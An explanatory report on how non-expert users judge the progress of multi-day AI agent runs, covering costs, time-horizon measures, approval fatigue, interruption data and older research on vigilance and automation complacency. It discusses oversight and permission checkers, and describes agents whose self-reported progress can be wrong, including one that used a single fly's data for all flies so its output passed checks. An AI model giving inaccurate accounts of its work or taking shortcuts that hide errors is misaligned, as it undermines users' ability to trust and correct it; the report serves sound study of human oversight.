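# How non-expert users judge the progress of long-running AI agents and decide when to intervene

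## What does it mean to supervise an agent that works for days?

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal by choosing and taking many steps itself, using software tools such as a web browser, a file store or a program that executes code. A chatbot answers a question in seconds and the user then decides what to do next, but an agent may work for hours or days on a single request, and it costs money as it works. A run is the stretch of work from the user's request until the agent finishes or is stopped. During a run, the user has something like a supervisor's job, which is to find out how the work is going and decide whether to step in.

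Many of these supervisors are non-expert users, people who can say what result they want but cannot judge the agent's methods or its intermediate work. Who counts as a non-expert depends on the task. An accountant is an expert when an agent prepares tax tables but not when it builds a website. Few studies observe non-experts supervising an agent over several days as its budget runs down. Most figures on long runs come from programmers and AI researchers, who can understand what their agents produce.

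In a hypothetical example, a shop owner who cannot program gives an agent five days and $400 to clean ten years of sales records and build a stock forecast, an estimate of how much of each product she will need to order. The job has ten parts of equal weight. The early parts clean the records, in which one product appears under three names, some months are missing and a former employee entered refunds as sales. The later parts build the forecast and test it against past years. Spread evenly, the budget would come to $80 a day, or $40 a part, but an agent won't necessarily spend it evenly.

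### The loop and the trace

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file by itself, so the software around it, often called a harness, supplies tools and passes text back and forth. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, notes that most agents, from coding agents to personal assistants, share the same basic loop.

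Each turn of the loop starts with the context, which is all the text the model is given: the request, any standing instructions, and a record of earlier steps. The model reads the context and writes the next step, such as a command to open the sales file for 2019. The harness runs the command and adds the result, which might be a table of sales or an error message, to the context. Then the next turn begins. The loop ends when the model writes that the job is finished, when it asks the user a question, or when it reaches a limit on time or money. The basic loop doesn't separately check whether the job is actually finished, so someone has to add that check.

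The user sees this work only through the trace, a record of the run that contains plans, actions, explanations, screenshots and files. The shop owner's trace might hold a list of ten parts with some of them ticked, a line reading "merging duplicate product names", several hundred commands she doesn't understand, and a spreadsheet she can open. She may treat any of these as a progress signal, a sign of how far the work has come, but they are not equally good evidence. The spreadsheet is part of the work itself, and an error message comes from a tool. The model wrote the ticks and explanations to describe its own work, and such descriptions are sometimes wrong.

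### Why the bill grows as the run goes on

Providers bill for the tokens a model reads and writes on each turn of the loop. A token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of a word. The model retains nothing between turns, so the harness has to resend the context each time, and the context keeps growing.

Suppose that each turn adds *a* tokens to the context. Turn number *k* then involves reading about *ka* tokens, and *n* turns involve reading

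*a* + 2*a* + … + *na* = *a* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads all the earlier text, a hundred turns produce 200,000 tokens of text but about 10 million tokens of reading. Real bills grow more slowly because providers commonly charge less for text the model has just read, and harnesses replace older parts of the context with summaries. But the owner still pays for the text the model processes, whatever the quality of the result, so a day of retrying a method that cannot work may cost as much as a day of good progress. The total is also hard to predict because nobody knows in advance how many turns a job will take.

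According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI valued its own researchers' median use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 per person per day, based on its list prices for customers. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. These users are specialists at a company that makes agents, and they often run several at once, so the figures are no guide to what a shop would pay. At the median rate, $400 would cover about four hours of use if the daily total were spread evenly over 24 hours.

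### How a run survives for days

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and over five days a process may crash or a connection may fail. A long run therefore depends on what the harness saves outside the model. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes agents that are asleep most of the time and use no tokens while they sleep. An event wakes the agent, the loop runs for a while, and the agent saves a record of what happened that it can read when it next wakes.

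Prakash describes a technique for recovering from crashes called durable execution. The harness records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program restarts from the beginning, skips the recorded steps, and uses their results to return to where it was. Prakash gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve a price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent works in short bursts and spends most of the time waiting.

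When an agent resumes from saved notes, it may lack anything it failed to write down, and it restores wrong results along with right ones. Prakash warns that a durable record isn't necessarily correct. If the shop owner's agent counted refunds as sales on Monday and marked that part complete, it will resume on Thursday with the mistake in place.

It is unclear how far notes and handovers can extend a run. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) observes that longer human work is easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a month-long project often benefits from a written plan and separate assignments. If this had no limit, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep advancing a project of any size, with some managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a long project rely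 on a sense of the whole that a list of tickets doesn't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without it might itself take two months. The shop owner's ten parts have the same problem on a smaller scale, since an early decision about which product names to merge, recorded in one line, determines which products the forecast can later distinguish.

### How long can agents work?

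The best-known answer comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, and people often misread it. METR's researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a measure called the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It gives each agent six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the person's time and *h* the horizon, the curve has the form

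probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that puts it at about a work week, and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

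Those 27 hours are how long the task would take a person. They measure the task's difficulty, and METR says explicitly that they do not measure how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 27-hour task might take an agent less than a day. But an agent can also run for five days on something a person would finish in an afternoon, if it keeps repeating steps without making progress or waits for a reply.

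In OpenAI's figures for October, agents' total running time was much longer than the tasks they were given. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours a day, which was possible only because many researchers ran four or more agents at once. Without anyone stepping in, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had risen since March, from 23% and 13%, though the researchers had also changed what they delegated.

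The gap between 27 hours and these results matters because the shop owner's job is more like OpenAI's everyday tasks than METR's. METR's main suite consists of self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity whose solutions a program can check. The results were weaker when METR used more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

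The horizon estimate is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, found the doubling time stable. But it also calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would lower the 27-hour estimate to about 12 hours or raise it to about 62.

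Succeeding half the time is a low standard for someone paying $400. Suppose the agent had an 80% chance of getting each of the owner's ten parts right, independently of the others, and nobody caught the failures. All ten parts would come out right in only about 11% of runs (0.8^10). The independence is unrealistic, but the calculation shows roughly why a capable agent still needs a supervisor on a long job.

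### What the user can do, and what she has to judge

At any moment the shop owner can wait, look, ask, correct, take over, restart or stop. Waiting while the agent works is a decision to keep paying for it. Looking means opening the trace or, better, one of the files. Asking uses a few tokens, and the answer comes from the same model whose work is in doubt.

Pausing, correcting, taking over, restarting and stopping are all interventions, meaning acts that change a run in progress. The owner can correct the agent by telling it that negative amounts are refunds. She can take over only the parts of the job that call for knowledge of the shop, such as deciding whether "blue mug L" and "mug, large, blue" are one product, while a programmer could take over almost any part. Restarting gives up some of the work she has paid for, and it may not help. METR found that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes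 to three hours, an agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a task is one the agent always fails, restarting with the same request leads to another failure. Stopping leaves her with whatever the agent has finished by then, which may be useful, as clean sales records are even without a forecast.

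To choose among these, she has to judge how much of the work is done, whether it is the right work, and whether the rest is worth paying for. Suppose that by the end of the third day the agent has spent $240 and marked six of the ten parts as done.

The ticks suggest that 60% of the work is done. If she has checked the results of two parts against her own till receipts and found them correct, her verified progress is 20%. Verified progress counts only the work confirmed by a check that doesn't rely on the agent's word. The other four ticked parts may also be correct, but she doesn't know yet.

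The owner also has to judge whether the agent is doing the right work, since it can complete six parts competently and still be building something she has no use for. It may be forecasting revenue when she needs to know how many items she will sell, or it may have dropped every product with a gap in its sales, including the seasonal ones she most wants to plan for. This kind of gradual departure from what the user asked for or would accept is called drift. The owner is better placed than a hired programmer to notice it, because she knows what the forecast is for and what sells in December, but she can use that knowledge only when the agent shows her its work in a form she can read.

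To judge the price of the rest, she compares the $160 still in the budget, plus anything more the agent may need, with what a finished forecast would add to what she already has. The $240 is spent whichever way she decides. If the six parts are sound and the forecast would spare her one bad order of winter stock, she may gladly pay the remainder. If a supplier has meanwhile offered her a free forecast, she might sensibly stop the run even though it has gone well.

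## How do people watch and interrupt agents in practice?

Most of the evidence on how users supervise agents comes from programmers, who adopted agents early and whose tools log each approval and interruption. The largest source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The company calls this a turn, but it can contain many turns of the loop, so we call it a stretch here. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches ran for more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Most of these users were presumably at their keyboards, and very little of the data can be about agents left alone from Monday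 to Friday.

### Approvals and interruptions

At the time, Claude Code asked for the user's permission before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval to let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while those with about 750 used it in over 40%.

Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of stretches of work, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A session contains many stretches, so the chance of at least one interruption per session is higher. At the 9% rate, a session of 20 stretches would include at least one interruption about 85% of the time (1 − 0.91^20), if interruptions were independent. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode lead to an interruption, but it counts the software stopping to consult the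 user, not the user stopping the software.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%), or had changed their requirements (5%). A non-expert, such as a shop owner, could interrupt for most of these reasons, but the most common one often requires technical knowledge that she lacks.

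Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still be asking at the wrong moments.

The best figure for longer tasks comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. Here too, the hours refer to the time a person would need, not the agents' running time, but they are estimates. The users all worked in OpenAI's research organization, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An automated classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

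That figure shows that most successful tasks of this size had some human help, but not that they would have failed without it. Comparing them with failed tasks wouldn't show this either, because people step in more when an agent is visibly in trouble. Interventions could therefore be more common in failed tasks even if every one of them was useful.

### What is a click on "approve" worth?

Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic's engineers attribute this to approval fatigue, in which people click through so many requests that they stop reading them closely. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

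Users can review requests carefully and still approve almost all of them. If only three requests in a hundred deserve a refusal, a perfectly attentive user will approve the other 97. To judge whether users are careful, we need to know whether they refuse the right requests.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. It had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated checker blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

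The result is somewhat less convincing because the testers had no project of their own to lose, and the company published the study to support replacing human approval with its own checker. But low stakes can't easily explain the decline, since the stakes were just as low at the start of a session. The testers who got through 50 requests may have been the faster clickers to begin with.

The same company found that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and cover the whole approach. Rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a revision, so the 39% doesn't measure how many plans were bad. But it suggests that people who routinely approve commands will still object when they have something to judge.

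Programmers say they are more careful than the testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider privileges. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, reading nothing, and testing the result afterwards.

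Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may come from tiredness or a deadline. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules that some of them wrote in advance about which consequences to allow blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. People explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up.

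Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automated checker by default, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In late October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The approval figures from February therefore date from when users saw many more approval prompts than they do now.

Someone worried about progress may lose little by relying on the checker instead of approving every command by hand. The checker looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own files and systems, so it wouldn't catch an agent that counts refunds as sales. A user approving each command would probably miss that mistake too.

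### Do people learn when to look?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruption as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, and perhaps they are better at telling when that is. But it is also possible that individual users didn't change, because people who reach 750 sessions are an unusual group and may have worked this way from the first day.

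The dates make this second explanation hard to dismiss. The company included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and published its results on 18 February 2026. Anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, a pace few casual users keep up.

A made-up example shows that differences in who stays could produce both trends. Suppose 100 people start. Twenty of them always auto-approve and interrupt 19% of stretches. The other 80 approve each action by hand and interrupt 1.5%. Everyone does the same amount of work, and nobody ever changes their habits. At the start, auto-approval covers 20% of sessions, and the interruption rate is

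0.20 × 19% + 0.80 × 1.5% = 5%.

Now suppose that 15 of the auto-approvers and 20 of the others carry on to 750 sessions. Auto-approval now covers 15 sessions in 35, or 43%, and the interruption rate is

(15 × 19% + 20 × 1.5%) / 35 = 9%.

Both numbers in the example match the published ones, though no one in it has learned anything. The gap between 19% and 1.5% is large, but we should expect some gap, because a person who never sees a permission request can object only by interrupting.

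Some evidence suggests that individuals do change over time, mostly by paying less attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This decline is contrary to the trend among customers, although the staff figure counts interventions per session and the agent itself was improving.

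The company acknowledges two other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings encourage newcomers to approve each action.

Many users seem to relax as an agent becomes familiar, but it is unclear whether they also get better at choosing when to interrupt. We can't tell from the published rates which interruptions were well timed and which were pointless. Answering the question would take a study that follows the same users over time, on comparable tasks, and checks whether their interruptions increasingly coincide with real faults.

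### Types of user, and how predictable they are

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, studied everyday tasks instead of programming. They asked 20 people aged 20 to 30 to complete 20 short tasks each in a web browser with an agent's help. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as comparing the mileage of two used cars, and each participant chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the participant could let the agent proceed, pause it or take over. The shared tasks took about two minutes on average.

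The researchers described each participant by how often they stepped in, how many steps they took compared with the agent, how late in the task they acted, and whether they handed control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into groups:

| Type | How often they step in | When | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | The agent does nearly the whole task |
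| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | Control passes back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The user hands control back |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | The user tends to finish the task |

The researchers told the algorithm to find four groups, so the result doesn't show that there are exactly four kinds of user. The groups are also small, with 20 people in total.

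Participants intervened when the agent made a mistake, repeated steps without making progress, or reached a web page that was too difficult for it to use. They also intervened over preferences they had never stated. For example, someone who asked for toothpaste might not mention a brand until the agent started choosing the wrong one. This matters for longer runs because watching an agent can help users discover what they want, as well as see whether they are getting it.

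Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user was about to intervene. Their best model was right 85.3% of the time. So is a rule that always predicts no intervention, because people stepped in at only 37 of the 251 test steps. A more informative measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted interventions that really happened) with recall (the share of real interventions that the model predicted):

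F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best model raised alarms at 16 steps, 8 of them correctly, and missed 29 of the 37 interventions. That gave it a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.22 and an F1 of about 0.30. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two worked examples and time to reason, had a slightly higher F1 of 0.32. It caught 21 interventions but raised 74 false alarms.

The 61 to 63% improvement in accuracy reported in the abstract is relative to the same models before training, which did far worse than the rule that never predicts an intervention. The test also excluded hands-off users, since they gave the models nothing to predict. Sixteen people who tried an agent that used the predictions rated it 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the earlier version. The ratings covered things like effort and sense of control, so they don't show whether the work itself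 improved. Based on these results, an agent could not reliably predict when its user would want to step in, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Checking before and after the run

Watching an agent work may be a smaller part of supervision than it sounds. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the authors' own employer, Microsoft. They sorted what the developers did into four forms of oversight work:

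- *A priori control* means setting limits before handing over a task, for example with standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete.
- *Co-planning* means drafting a plan with the agent and breaking the job into pieces small enough to test.
- *Real-time monitoring* means following the agent as it works and stepping in when necessary.
- *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the result.

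In the interviews, developers most often described reviewing an agent's work after it had finished. Real-time monitoring was rare, and most developers never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked. When they noticed trouble during a run, they tended to rely on rough signs, such as the run taking unusually long. One developer found that an agent seldom got back on track after a correction, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

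Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and short. A year later, Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during the work, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the survey allowed several answers, and ticking a box for something you sometimes do is different from describing a normal working day.

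Reviewing everything afterwards is slow, so the developers took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, gives an example of how checking the result can fail. (Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two works aren't fully independent.) Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Its final numbers fell within the accepted margin, so a check of the output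 alone would have passed them.

When the team checked the agent's procedure, they found that it had used one fly's data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer, with no sign of the error in the output.

Reading the full record of a run is rarely practical, however. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The laboratory's lead researcher used a quicker check for a different task, labeling when a fly's leg was on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines didn't rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

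The shop owner could make a similar check with a chart of monthly sales. If she knows that mugs sell best in December and the chart peaks in June, she has found a problem without reading any code. But this kind of check catches only some errors. In the laboratory, the leg plot would still look right if moving data between two programming languages shifted every label by one video frame, which could happen because one language counts from zero and the other from one.

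Passi and Singh argue that users can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing, and have some real control over it. They also argue that agent developers have put more effort into pause buttons and approval requests than into helping people tell when to use them.

### What is known about people without technical training?

Very little of this evidence concerns non-expert users. The Claude Code data come overwhelmingly from software work, OpenAI's intervention figure comes from its own research staff, and both interview studies recruited people who build software. The biologists and computer scientists in the laboratory study were experts in the analyses they checked. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before releasing it. Non-expert users lack the expertise to do the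 work themselves, and Anthropic expects the move from approving actions to monitoring runs to be slower, or to take a different form, where checking the work requires that same expertise.

Non-expert users are already using agents. OpenAI reports that its legal and recruiting departments now use Codex, its coding agent, as their main AI tool. By May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual users outside the company had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. Some of those users are surely programmers. The figures also don't show how people supervise the work they hand over.

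The participants in the web study are the closest to ordinary users. Still, 14 of the 19 who answered rated their familiarity with agents at five or more out of seven, although 11 of the 20 asked for help installing the software. More importantly, Huq and colleagues gave them work that anyone can judge without training, such as noticing that an agent has put the wrong sweater in the basket. The tasks lasted minutes and the researchers paid for the tokens, so no participant had to decide whether to pay for another day of a doubtful run.

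The most informative evidence may come from programmers working outside their own field. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they usually have to trust the model when working with an unfamiliar code library. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought it looked right, but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code. A third gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed, though two agents can misread a request in the same way. All three could at least read code, unlike the shop owner.

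## What does research on supervising automation predict?

Few studies cover non-experts, so the next best evidence comes from research on people who supervised machines before AI agents existed. Psychologists have studied radar observers, pilots and plant operators since the 1940s, usually in simulators and for minutes or hours at a time. Papers on AI agents often cite this work, but only some of it applies to a shop owner whose agent runs for five days.

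### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched for the blips that marked German submarines. Despite long training and an obvious reason to pay attention, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer that moved in single steps and reported the occasional double step. According to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

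Many later experiments found the same fall, now called the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. People also miss more signals when signals are rare or when irrelevant events go by quickly. Observers who had practiced with frequent signals did better in a later test than those who had practiced with rare ones, whether signals in that test were frequent or rare.

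The obvious explanation is that people stop seeing properly, but it is often wrong. Signal detection theory separates an observer's ability to tell signals from non-signals from their willingness to report one. The ability, or sensitivity, is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Suppose an observer starts by reporting 80% of real signals and wrongly reporting 20% of non-signals, which gives *d′* = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. An hour later the rates are 60% and 8%, which gives 0.25 + 1.41 = 1.66. The observer can tell the two apart as well as before, but now wants more evidence before speaking up. Many experiments show this pattern, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are and adjust their expectations. Sensitivity itself seems to fall only in very demanding tasks.

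### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied the half-hour limit to factories and power plants. If nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for longer than that, an automatic alarm has to monitor for unlikely faults instead. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

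Bainbridge's central irony is that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These include taking over in an emergency, which takes more skill than normal operation. The operator's skill fades without practice, so the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

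A second irony is that the operator has to check the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If a computer makes decisions faster than a person, and on more information, the operator can't verify them as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule it.

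Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. A gradual decline in performance is hard for a supervisor to spot, though engineers often admire systems that decline this way. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously."

The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and on experience of process plants, and reports no new experiment. Researchers have since tested its main points a good deal.

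### Losing track, and trusting a steady machine

Bainbridge observed that plant operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Researchers now call this situation awareness, which is noticing a system's current state, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. An operator who takes over without it has to act on very little information.

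In a 1995 experiment, researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, and then made the program fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the low awareness was the change from actively working on the problem to passively following the program's solution. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a later simulation with 30 people, who also recovered less well from a failure when they had no part in carrying out the task.

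Other research concerns complacency, or checking a system too little because it seems to be working. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults use a flight simulation for twelve ten-minute blocks. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored four meters and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions the program missed, during which a green "OK" light stayed on.

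For half the participants, the program caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between these two levels. People with the alternating program soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, but detection stayed low in the constant group, with no significant difference between people whose program caught 14 malfunctions and those whose program caught 9. People seem to have formed an early opinion of a constant program and stopped updating it, even when it missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions.

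*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in all. The gap between steady and varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when watching the meters was the only task, people caught faults very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. So complacency depends on having something else to do, as a shop owner always has. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

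### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation can gather information, analyze it, choose an action or carry the action out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more within each stage. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that several of them published in 2014. The meta-analysis found that a higher degree of automation helps when the automation works and hurts when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

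The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The degree of automation correlated at 0.51 with routine performance and at −0.34 with performance after people had to take over by hand. Six studies compared automation that only analyzed information with automation that also chose the action. Their correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after takeover, but only two of the six measured takeover. The −0.34 is firmer because it comes from nine studies, five of which found that more automation made performance after takeover worse.

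Researchers disagree about whether the effect holds for professionals. All but four of the 18 studies used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues reply that the study didn't test a failure of the automation, which guided operators through procedures and kept working while a valve in the plant broke. The study also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern. I find the first objection the strongest, because automation that still works could easily help operators respond to a broken valve. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

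### How long can a robot be left alone?

Robotics researchers had a more practical problem, which was how many robots one person could run. In the early 2000s the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed measuring a robot's neglect tolerance: how long it can go without human attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back up. If *N* is the neglect tolerance and *I* the interaction time, the number of identical robots one person can run, called the fan-out, is roughly

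fan-out = (*N* + *I*)/*I* = *N*/*I* + 1.

If each robot can be left alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one operator can manage five robots, a fan-out of 5, because the operator can serve four others before the first needs help again. This is an upper limit, because two robots may need help at the same moment and the operator loses time remembering what each one was doing.

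Suppose the shop owner's agent stays on course for four hours, after which she needs half an hour to catch up and correct it. The formula gives a fan-out of 9, and a single agent would take about 11% of her time. But if she leaves it overnight for 12 hours, the last eight hours fall outside its neglect tolerance. If the agent costs $80 a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, she spends about $27 on work below her standard and may also have to pay to redo it.

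A robot's operator can often see when its neglect tolerance has run out, because the robot is stuck against a wall. The owner of an agent would have to estimate its neglect tolerance from past runs. She can't use METR's time horizon instead, because an agent may go wrong early even in a task much shorter than that horizon. Interaction time is also likely to be longer for someone who can't read most of the trace. Many of OpenAI's researchers attempt a fan-out of four or more, but the company's figures don't measure how well they supervise each agent.

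### Why people ignore warnings

Automatic warnings may not make up for people being bad at watching. *Humans and Automation*, a paper on how people use and misuse automated systems, identifies false alarms as a common reason people neglect these systems. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, meaning how common the fault is.

Imagine a program that checks each step of the owner's run. Let *p* be the share of steps with a serious fault, *d* the share of faults that trigger a warning, and *f* the share of sound steps that trigger one by mistake. The chance that a warning is genuine is

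*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Improving an agent can make warnings about its faults much less believable, even when the warning program is as accurate as before. Suppose the program catches 90% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 10 steps in 1,000 are faulty, it gives 9 genuine warnings and about 50 false ones, so about 15% of its warnings are genuine. If a better agent makes only one faulty step in 1,000, the program gives an average of 0.9 genuine warnings and still about 50 false ones, so less than 2% are genuine.

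Whether the owner should ignore warnings depends on the costs and on how likely a warning is to be true. If checking a warning takes $2 worth of her time and catching a fault saves $40, a 15% chance of a real fault makes checking worth about $6, so she should check each warning even though most are false. At a 2% chance, checking is worth less than a dollar, so ignoring the warning is sensible. But she may get used to ignoring warnings while the agent is doing well, and keep ignoring them when it reaches a part of the job it handles badly.

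The same problem partly explains the many false alarms in the web-browsing study by Huq and colleagues, because users intervened at only a small share of the steps.

### Which predictions survive with AI agents?

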